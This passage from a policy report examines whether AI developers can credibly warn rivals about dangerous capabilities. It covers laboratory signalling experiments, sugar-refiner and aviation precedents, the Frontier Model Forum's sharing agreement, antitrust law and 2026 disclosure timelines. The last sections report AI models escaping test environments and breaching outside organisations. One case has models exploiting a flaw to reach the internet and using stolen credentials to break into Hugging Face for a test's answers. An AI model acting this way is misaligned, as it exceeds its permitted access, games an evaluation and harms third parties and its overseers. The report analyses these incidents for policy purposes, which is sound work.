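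### Differences between the participants and developers

None of these experiments put companies or AI developers in either role. The students in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment earned an average of $36.55 for sessions of about 100 minutes, while delaying a model can affect a developer's whole business.

Larger stakes would probably reduce overcommunication. People may tell the truth because they dislike lying, in which case a bigger reward for lying should tempt more of them, or because they have not thought through the game, which a company can pay experts to do. The same expertise should make B more suspicious of silence, which would give A more reason to disclose what it can prove. The experiments therefore probably overstate how reliable unchecked warnings would be between developers, and may understate how effective proof would be.

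A company's lawyers may stop it from making a false statement, but they may also advise against a true one that could create liability. Developers would then lie less than students in experiments do, but they would also disclose less, so B would have more silence and more vague statements to interpret.

Long relationships encourage honesty, but the main experiments changed players' partners between rounds, which removed most of the value of a reputation. Fréchette and colleagues note that in experiments where two firms compete, players collude when the pairs are fixed but not when they change at random. Developers that expect to deal with each other for years may therefore share more truthfully than strangers in a laboratory, although the same relationship could help them coordinate against their customers.

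Real developers can also communicate in more ways than the subjects in these experiments. Blume, Lai and Lim, in their survey of the experiments, distinguish conveying private information from asking questions and making promises or threats. If B could ask A which tests it ran and how hard its staff tried, A would find it harder to mislead B with a true but incomplete statement.

But larger stakes and professional advice do not guarantee full disclosure. Fréchette and colleagues cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades in which unraveling also failed, even though the businesses could lose customers.

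## Records of rivals sharing information in other industries

It is easier to count the reports that companies made than to find out whether the reports were true or changed anything, because often only the company itself knows the truth. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter also knows the truth and can tell exactly how honest each message was.

### Sugar refiners

In 1928, all but one of the fifteen American companies that refined cane sugar formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. The industry had too much capacity, and refiners had been winning customers with secret discounts. The institute's code required them to announce their prices openly and give every customer the same terms. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) uses trial testimony and the private notes of Louis Place, a vice-president of one of the smaller refiners,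 to reconstruct how the institute worked.

Each refiner sent the institute weekly figures on how much sugar it had produced, delivered and held in stock. The staff replaced each company's name with a code letter, added up the figures, and sent members only the totals, including those for each state. Before the institute existed, a trade journal already published estimates of national production and deliveries, but refiners knew little about particular regions beyond their own business there. Genesove and Mullin found no sign that anyone leaked an individual company's figures.

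Arbuckle Brothers, the fifth-largest refiner, would not promise to hand over whatever data the institute might ask for later, so the founders agreed that no reporting plan would bind a member that had not approved it.

The institute never audited the figures for production, deliveries or sales. Ziv's theory predicts that competitors who can mislead each other always will, yet Genesove and Mullin found only one apparent case of deliberate misreporting. Customers had thirty days to take delivery of the sugar they had bought, and refiners had to report contracts still awaiting delivery instructions. In January 1930, two refiners, including the largest, American Sugar, admitted that they had accepted dummy instructions from the grocery chain A&P and reported those contracts as settled. National, the second-largest refiner, had refused similar instructions from A&P and had evidence that other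 refiners had accepted them. It announced that it would withhold its own contract figures, but agreed a week later to supply them on the understanding that everyone would report honestly.

Genesove and Mullin suggest that a convincing lie was hard to tell, because a false figure had to fit what other people already knew. Brokers and customers talked, and a refiner's purchases of raw sugar gave a rough idea of its production. But a lie that nobody discovered would not appear in Place's notes, which mostly cover January 1929 to July 1930. There is therefore stronger evidence that refiners rarely caught each other lying than that they rarely lied.

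Weekly reporting also gave refiners more reason to protect their reputations. In the earlier reputation example, nearly five later dealings kept A honest. Refiners would file that many reports in about a month, but an AI developer could need more than a year to release that many major models.

### What the largest refiners withheld

Sales figures were more sensitive than production figures because unusually high sales could reveal a secret discount. American Sugar, which had a quarter of the market, refused to report its sales, and three other refiners then stopped reporting theirs. In March 1929, the institute began sending sales totals only to refiners that reported their own.

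This worked for a while. California and Hawaiian, the third-largest refiner, joined the institute in September 1929 but stopped reporting its sales in February 1930 because five others were not reporting theirs. By March, three refiners refused under any conditions and four more refused unless everyone took part, which left eight. Two months later only four were still reporting, and the institute gave up collecting sales figures.

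Genesove and Mullin think the largest refiners may have been able to judge the market from their own sales, so they would have given away more information than they received. Each company that left also made the total less informative about the market and more revealing about the companies that remained. If only two companies report, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

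American Sugar had a plausible innocent reason for withholding its sales figures. Colonial, a small company that others accused of breaking the code, also withheld its figures, and Genesove and Mullin regard this as almost an admission of guilt. The contrast fits the theory that unraveling fails when the listener can't tell why the speaker is silent.

An exchange between AI developers could fail in the same way. The developer with the most advanced model probably has the most to share and the least to learn from the others. If developers can see others' findings only by sharing their own, that developer has little reason to join, although its findings would be the most useful as early warnings.

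The figures that refiners did share affected their decisions. Place, for example, used them to argue that his company was not holding too much sugar in Illinois, where it made 16.5% of sales but held only 8.9% of stocks. The institute as a whole also raised prices. Within a year, it had doubled the industry's Lerner index, the gap between price and the cost of producing one more unit, as a share of price.

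### Confidential reports in aviation

American pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report close calls, hazards and their own violations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, this arrangement keeps a buffer between the people who report safety lapses and the people who punish them.

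NASA removes the names of people and companies from each report. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes (NASA, 2016). Someone who broke a rule may also avoid a penalty if they meet several conditions, including proof that they sent a report within ten days (NASA, 2008). These promises seem to have held. The director told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years and one million reports.

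Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, counted more than 1.8 million reports to the system since 1976, now about 100,000 a year. These counts don't measure how safe flying is, because a rise could mean more incidents or more willingness to report them.

They also do not show how accurate the reports are. The analysts who read them have a combined 175,000 hours of flying experience, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, so they are well placed to notice an implausible account. But once NASA removes the identifying details, outside readers cannot trace a report to check it. Reporters may want to make their own conduct look better, but they have little reason to invent an incident, since their protection from penalties depends on filing a report, not on persuading a competitor to act on it. Other people in the cockpit or the control tower may also have seen what happened.

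There is some evidence that the reports have changed flying. If a report describes an urgent problem, NASA can alert the FAA or somebody else who can fix it. The programme's director also credited reports with leading to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight, such as take-off and landing. However, this is the programme's own account of its influence, and it does not measure how many accidents the programme prevented.

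A similar body could take confidential reports from AI developers' staff. Removing names would protect these staff less, because few companies have leading models and few employees know the results of a particular test. It would also remove information that rivals need, because developer B must know something about developer A's model to judge whether A's finding applies to B's own model.

### Peer review among nuclear operators

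American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends teams that include staff from other operators to evaluate each plant. These reviewers can watch the plant at work, so they do not have to rely on a written report from its owner.

Nuclear operators have unusually good reasons to accept peer review. They seldom compete for the same customers, so a visitor who learns how a plant works can rarely use the knowledge to take its business. An accident at one plant can also turn the public and regulators against all of them. It is hard to tell how much safer peer review made the plants, because the government also tightened its own rules after the accident that led to the reviews.

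AI developers also have reason to fear a public reaction against the whole industry. But a reviewer from a rival developer could learn a method worth a great deal of money.

### Cyber-threat sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged American companies to share signs of cyberattacks, such as an internet address that an attacker is using, with the government and with each other. In 2016, the federal cybersecurity agency started Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes these signs between participants' computers in real time. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that companies and other bodies outside the federal government had no readily available way to share such information before the act.

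The agency hides the source of each indicator. According to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Sunset*, the act also protects companies from liability for sharing, exempts the information they give the government from freedom-of-information requests, and shields sharing between companies from antitrust law.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The totals also include defensive measures, which are ways to detect or block an attack.

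| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The yearly totals depend heavily on individual participants. The total fell sharply in 2022 because one federal partner, which had shared about 9 million items, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined and supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

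The number of participants halved in 2021, although the act's protections were fully in force. Legal protection may be necessary for sharing, but it was not enough to keep participants in the programme. The DHS inspector general criticised the agency for doing too little to recruit new participants.

The auditors checked 34 unclassified items from 2023 and 2024 and judged that the agency had classified them correctly and shared them promptly, but they did not measure how many indicators pointed to real attacks. Recipients can test an indicator against the traffic on their own networks, and the agency now adds its own opinion score to help them filter out false alarms. But an earlier DHS OIG report found limited progress on improving quality, partly because few participants sent indicators back. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress, even though participation had grown in 2019 and 2020.

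There is even less evidence on whether the programme prevented attacks. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. They said the service was useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. The agency told the auditors that the volume of indicators bothered participants less than the difficulty of finding those relevant to their sector. In 2024 the agency stopped sharing classified indicators because it had concluded that any presumed successes did not justify the cost.

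The act has become less dependable. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the act lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026. Congress has since extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but a company with an urgent warning during a lapse could have to share it without protection.

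### How capability findings differ

The table compares these kinds of information with a dangerous-capability finding before release.

| What someone reports | Could others check it? | Would it go to a competitor? | Could lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refiner's production | Roughly, from its raw sugar purchases | Yes, but only within a total | Yes, by hiding a price cut |
| An aviation incident | Often, because other people saw it | Yes, but without company names | Rarely |
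| The state of a nuclear plant | Yes, by visiting | Seldom | Yes, but inspectors might notice |
| A sign of a cyberattack | Often, on their own networks | Sometimes | Rarely |
| A dangerous-capability finding | Hardly, without access to the model | Yes | Yes, by delaying a rival or avoiding delay |

AI developers compete as directly as the sugar refiners did, but their findings are harder to check than anything the refiners regularly shared. Refiners gave away little by reporting their exact production, because outsiders could already estimate it. Outsiders knew much less about refiners' sales, and the exchange of sales figures collapsed. Capability findings are more like sales figures in that outsiders have difficulty estimating them.

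AI incident reports resemble aviation reports more than capability disclosures do, because other people often have their own evidence of what happened. Developers will therefore probably find it easier to build a trustworthy exchange for incidents than for capability findings. But a well-used incident exchange would be weak evidence that developers were also sharing capability findings honestly.

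Frequent reports on routine test results could still help, though they would not replace access to the model. Rivals would have more chances to notice inconsistencies, and a developer that lied about one alarming result would have to make the lie fit everything else it had reported.

### When sharing supports collusion

The Sugar Institute's information exchange worked partly because the refiners were colluding. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) reports that the institute's rules made price cuts easier to see but never fixed prices or output. Members used their meetings to decide whether somebody had cheated and to explain actions that might look like cheating. A refiner that kept to the rules had a reason to report honestly, because its figures could clear it of suspicion.

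The Justice Department sued in 1931, and the refiners lost in the district court in 1934 and in the Supreme Court in 1936. They then dissolved the institute, although for a time they considered keeping a body that would only collect statistics. The exchange had helped the refiners plan better, but apparently not enough for them to continue it without collusion.

An exchange of safety warnings could serve the same two purposes. AI developers that agree to wait after a severe finding need to see whether the others are waiting. The same information would help them enforce an agreement to launch new models less often so that they could charge more for old ones. If two developers would both profit from a delay, neither has a reason to question an exaggerated warning, and their customers would pay higher prices as a result.

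Sharing only totals is one traditional safeguard. In 1921, the Supreme Court ruled against hardwood producers who gave each other the price and buyer of every sale. In 1925, it accepted an exchange among makers of maple flooring, whose association summarised or masked members' figures and released the summaries to the whole trade. But a total would do little to warn anyone about a particular model. Developers could instead omit prices, customers and launch plans from their messages, and let somebody outside the industry read the messages. If that person could also examine the evidence, they could challenge an exaggerated warning that suited every developer.

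Making an exchange more reliable does not remove this danger. In 1933, the refiners proposed a new code that would have corrected many of the original exchange's weaknesses by letting the institute's board demand statistics, audit members' books and seek damages from any company that refused. The secretary of agriculture rejected the code because it did not do enough to protect consumers.

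## The channels between developers and the law around them

Six of the largest AI companies have had a private channel for safety warnings since March 2025. It runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build such channels. All of the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information.

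According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum first spent a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. It also tried some smaller exchanges. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

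The agreement covers three kinds of information. The table's last column is an assessment of how easily a recipient could check a report without the sender's help.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Could a recipient check it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | Often, by trying the attack on its own model |
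| Threats | Possible attackers, methods of attack, signs of a cyberattack | Often, by searching its own records |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or model autonomy | Hardly, without access to the sender's model |

A dangerous-capability finding belongs in the third category, so a developer that finds one before release can report it through the Forum.

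The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine purposes for which recipients may use what they learn: detecting threats, preparing for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, looking for weaknesses in their own systems, and making model development safer. The last includes generating training data to fix a known safety gap.

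This list amounts to a promise not to copy, like the one that made conditional disclosure safe for developer A, and it is just as hard to enforce. Developer B may design a test around A's finding but may not use the finding to reach the same ability sooner. The list does not mention delaying a launch. B could probably justify a delay under its internal safety policies, but the Forum's description does not require one.

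### What the Forum has not made public

In the legal paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) remarked that very few details of the Forum's arrangement were public. The Forum has since explained the permitted uses. But its announcement, its February 2026 progress update and its issue brief do not include the text of the agreement or the number or dates of reports. They do not mention any duty to report or any procedure for checking whether a report is true.

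The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, so members probably have no duty to report. They may have a confidential way to check reports, but there is no public evidence of one.

Without a duty to report, or at least a list of the tests each member has run, developer B can infer little from developer A's silence. The missing dates are also a problem, because a report that arrives after A has released its model is too late to serve as an early warning.

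In its February update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had "successfully shared the covered information". Read literally, that includes capabilities of concern, but none of the examples that follow is a capability finding. They are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

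The Forum may have left such findings out because they are more sensitive, so the omission is weak evidence that members aren't sharing them. The omission still fits the theory, because jailbreaks are easier to check and reveal much less about how advanced the sender's next model is.

The Forum has also used shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or cybersecurity that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. Such a dataset helps B look for a danger in its own model, but B would not learn from it that A had already found one.

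In its issue brief, the Forum describes the first year's results as promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements to members' safety and security, but it gives no figures. The Forum says it kept the agreement narrow because it wanted to bring together the teams that build the technical defences and send them only information they could act on. Those teams are well placed to fix a jailbreak, but whether they can also get a launch postponed depends on how each company makes decisions.

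### An exchange for incidents

On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation published a draft for a different kind of channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft was written by a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 members, including technology companies and other organisations. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

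Under SAFE, a member would have four business days to report a security incident to the exchange and 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data. It would then have 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. The Forum has announced no such deadlines.

SAFE would also do more with the reports. The draft principles listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* include structured reviews of everything that might have contributed to an incident, from the model and its safeguards to the people supervising it. The exchange would be governed independently, and no single vendor could control its findings. But neither publication describes a power to inspect a company's records, so reviewers might have to rely on whatever the company sent them.

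This may be good enough for incidents, because a victim could contradict a developer that played one down. For example, OpenAI's models had hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, shortly before Hugging Face helped write the draft.

The draft also covers near misses. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that these would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes anything when an AI agent probes a boundary and fails to get through. A near miss can reveal a dangerous ability before it does any harm, which makes it the closest thing in SAFE to a capability finding. It is also harder to check than a successful attack, since there may be no victim with its own records.

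An ordinary test result would probably not trigger a report. If A's model breaks into a practice system that A built for that purpose, the test has worked as planned and no incident has occurred. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models prompted much of the concern, do not belong to the alliance, so they would not have to report anything.

### A standards body that is still a plan

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed setting up a standards body for the AI industry before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Its later report, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, also cites unnamed sources and says the three companies were pressing ahead without government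 oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The body was therefore still a plan at that point, and the companies' target date has not passed. The Information indexed its later article under "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", which may be what the companies intend to call the body.

Standards could give developers the shared vocabulary for dangerous capabilities that they now lack. If A and B used the same tests and scale, B would at least know what A was claiming and which tests A ought to have run, so it could treat a missing result as bad news. The body could provide both benefits without passing on any findings itself. But A could still make a false claim under common standards, and a body that answers to the three companies might hesitate to accuse one of them of exaggerating.

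### Telling a rival and agreeing to wait

Talks between competitors raise antitrust questions, and Felstead explains the US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

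The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private companies can all bring civil cases, and private plaintiffs bring most of them. Developers could therefore still be sued even if the federal government is friendly to them.

Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even if they would win. Anthropic asked the government in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. In 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together.

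By contrast, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in mid-September 2026 that the company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Asianet Newsable, which relayed a Bloomberg report, the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety and not about a broader agreement to slow down.

Both positions can be right, because sharing a warning is legally distinct from agreeing how to respond to it. Felstead shows this with Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal for "coordinated pausing". Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause work on any that fail. Other developers would then hear about the failure and pause work on similar models. All of them would resume once they had met safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

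| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | Considerable, because a court may treat it as an output restriction and illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Some, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
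| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Binding commitments to wait, the most promising option in game theory, carry the greatest legal risk. A contract that binds developers to wait is a pausing agreement. The version with little legal risk leaves both developers free to launch, so neither has much reason to believe that the other will wait.

The mutual auditor is an exception, because the features that make its warnings credible also make them easier to defend in court. An outsider would test every developer's models and notify the others of a failure, so B would not have to rely on A's account. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests, with no room for discretion, would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. He still sees a risk, because one company's failed test would reduce another company's output.

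### How antitrust officials have responded

Current and former antitrust officials mostly doubt that developers need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements from September 2026. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing laws were sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that no exemption is needed because those laws do not prohibit legitimate safety work.

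Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance. A company can also ask the department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Either would reassure developers about the federal agencies but would not bind courts hearing private or state cases.

Woodward alluded to a policy statement that the two agencies issued in 2014 on sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies concluded that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the statement dealt with technical material such as attack signatures, which it distinguished from competitively sensitive information such as prices, output, costs and strategic plans.

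Mondaq puts jailbreaks, misuse and incident reports on the safe side of that distinction. Discussions of model capabilities, release dates and investment in training are closer to the line. A rival that receives a capability finding before release learns what A's next model can do and may be able to infer when A will sell it. Companies with cautious lawyers would therefore share jailbreaks first and capability findings last, and the Forum's examples suggest the same order. Both the law and the difficulty of checking favor this order, so it is hard to tell which is responsible.

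A can reduce the legal risk by leaving commercial details out of its warning and letting B decide what to do. This makes the warning somewhat less persuasive, because B does not learn whether A will hold back its own model.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in November 2026 whether agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most of the experts it quotes opposed an exemption but saw some value in guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and does not name them, so their responses are more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

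One expert pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for a ban on competitive bidding by engineers. A third thought the lack of an exemption might discourage some useful cooperation, but preferred that to filling the law with special exceptions.

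### The Banks and Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want to write an exemption into law. The Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July contains the text that they proposed to add to the annual defence bill. The proposal covers six kinds of risk, which include AI that could:

- substantially help somebody make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
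- disrupt critical infrastructure;
- escape the control of the people responsible for it;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these dangers.

The other two concern theft and misuse by hostile countries. The text applies to risks that arise during development, training and testing, so it would cover a dangerous-capability finding made before release.

The proposal would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. It would also let them coordinate a delay, or some other limit on developing or releasing AI, if they first notify the attorney general in writing of the specific risk and the restriction they propose. They would not have to wait for approval, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop them. The notice would stay confidential, and the government could use it only to decide whether to go to court, not to warn other developers.

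The exemption applies only if safety is the exclusive purpose of the exchange, with at most an insubstantial part of the information serving any other purpose. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The part on sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued would have to show that it probably acted in good faith.

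The sponsors' public case is more about China than about warnings between rivals. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) emphasises espionage and distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one). The summary *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) claims that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on threat assessments, testing and safeguards, and notes that companies already have protection for sharing information about cyber threats but not AI threats. A similar argument for the bill in Just Security adds that competitive pressure leaves each company less time to evaluate risks and build safeguards. Kanter would reply that companies don't need protection for something that is already legal.

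### Whether the exemption has become law

On 13 July, the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table" without voting on it. This routine step keeps an amendment available for later. Ten days later, Banks and Schiff introduced the proposal as a separate bill, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion in the House. Latta also offered similar language for the House's defence bill, as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* shows.

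Reports from September leave it unclear whether the defence bill includes the exemption. According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg's source said that lawmakers had added the proposal to the bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but this does not show that it survived later negotiations.

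Congress had not finished the defence bill by the end of November, so the exemption could not yet have become law by that route. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions by mid-October. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* describes lawmakers still negotiating the text in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a fight over adding chip export controls to it. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes over in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed.

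### How an exemption could affect honesty

The exemption's good-faith condition has a useful side effect, as the worked example shows. When g is 3, A gains 2 if B believes a false alarm. Suppose A's warning to B exposes A to antitrust cases that would cost it 9, an invented and deliberately high figure.

| Law | Cost of a true warning | Cost of a false alarm | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 9 | 9 | Never warns |
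| Exemption for every warning | 0 | 0 | Would warn in both cases, so B ignores it |
| Exemption for good-faith warnings only | 0 | 9 × the chance that a court recognises the lie | Warns only if the finding is severe, provided that chance is at least 22% |

Without an exemption, A stays silent because warning B would cost more than 7, the most A would pay to stop B launching in the severe case. Exempting every warning removes the cost of both honest and dishonest warnings. In the last row, the cost falls mainly on false alarms.

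An honest A could also fail to prove its good faith, but it would still give a true warning as long as the chance of failing was below about 78%. The burden of proof gives A a reason to keep careful records of its tests, which could later help others check its claims.

But the condition can discourage lying only if the exchange would be illegal without the exemption. If Kanter is right and ordinary safety warnings are already lawful, A loses nothing by failing to qualify. The condition would then discourage lying only in agreements to delay, where the antitrust risk is much greater. The proposal also does not require anyone to share, and it gives B no way to check whether a warning is true before deciding what to do.

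### Reports that go to the authorities

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most capable models, and the European Union regulates them through its AI Act. These laws require developers to report to public authorities. Under the EU's law, for example, developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under California's, they must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could include a finding made before release.

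None of this gives a rival the right to hear about a finding. An authority may be able to demand more evidence than a competitor could, but B benefits only if the authority passes on a warning before B launches.

Congress may replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to publish information about their most capable models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents, and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its supporters hoped for a hearing in November. In a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies, including Nvidia, SpaceX and four members of the Forum, also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An auditor could give B a reason to believe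 A's warning, but only if A let B see the auditor's conclusions.

The Forum warns that badly designed reporting duties can discourage voluntary sharing, because a developer will tell other companies less about a problem if doing so obliges it to report the problem to a regulator as well. The Forum also argues that broad definitions would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable reports because companies would not have had time to find the cause. It would leave early warning signs and minor incidents to voluntary channels.

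The Forum's members would have to comply with these duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. The argument is still plausible, because the possibility of an investigation makes it riskier to give an honest warning. A duty to disclose findings can also discourage testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite showed. But a voluntary channel leaves A free to withhold its worst results, and the Forum has published too little to show that its members don't withhold theirs.

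Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by barring regulators from penalising a developer on the basis of what it voluntarily told its rivals, much as an existing rule protects confidential aviation reports. The new rule would have to leave the original duty in place, or a developer could escape an investigation by telling a rival first.

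## What developers disclosed in 2026, when and to whom

No law obliged AI developers to warn each other in 2026, so each developer decided whom to tell about dangerous findings and incidents, and when. The table covers six cases. Two concern capabilities that a developer found before general release, and the other four concern models that entered systems without permission.

| Case | Event or finding | Developer knew | Others told | Told first | What prompted the disclosure | Model's release |
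|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | By April | By April | April | Selected partners | A plan to let defenders fix software first | Partners only |
| Google: breaches during a test | May | Not established | September | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI: entry into Australia's Medicare portal | June | Not established | September | Australian government | Possibly a wider review of its models' activity | Not established |
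| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face | Contact with Hugging Face | None; the main model was internal |
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | Not established | 30 July | Not established | Not established | One of the three models was internal |
| OpenAI: Astra's possible "Critical" cyber ability | 6 August | 6 August | 7 August | The public | Expert assessments and recent tests | From 3 September |

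Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of the breaches by Anthropic's models to April. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* takes the June date for the Australian case from a complaint that California filed against OpenAI in November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but it gives no dates.

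### How long outsiders waited

Several cases have only a month for one of the dates, so the delay is a range.

| Case | From event or finding to disclosure | From developer's knowledge to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 1 day | 1 day |
| Hugging Face | 8 days after the attack ended | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 63 to 121 days | Not established |
| Anthropic's three breaches | 91 to 120 days after the earliest | Not established |
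| Google's breaches | 93 to 152 days | Not established |

OpenAI appears to have reported promptly in the two cases where the date of discovery is known, but it supplied both dates itself. In the other three cases, involving Google, Anthropic and the Medicare portal, at least two months passed between the breach and its disclosure. Those dates are consistent with either a monitoring problem, where the developer discovered the breach late and reported it quickly, or concealment, where it knew for months before reporting.

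The delay matters to rivals whatever caused it. Anthropic's earliest breach and Google's happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had heard in May or June that other developers' models were escaping their test environments, it might have isolated its own models more carefully. This is far from certain, though, because OpenAI had warning signs from its own models and did not act on them.

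Anthropic published its account nine days after OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face. One developer's disclosure may lead others to search their own records, or make it less embarrassing to publish what they already know. Either could explain the timing, or it could be a coincidence.

### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack

Several OpenAI models escaped their test environment while the company was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to KQED, they exploited an unknown flaw and moved across the company's research network to a computer connected to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test's answers, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Fortune (2026) identifies the test as ExploitGym.

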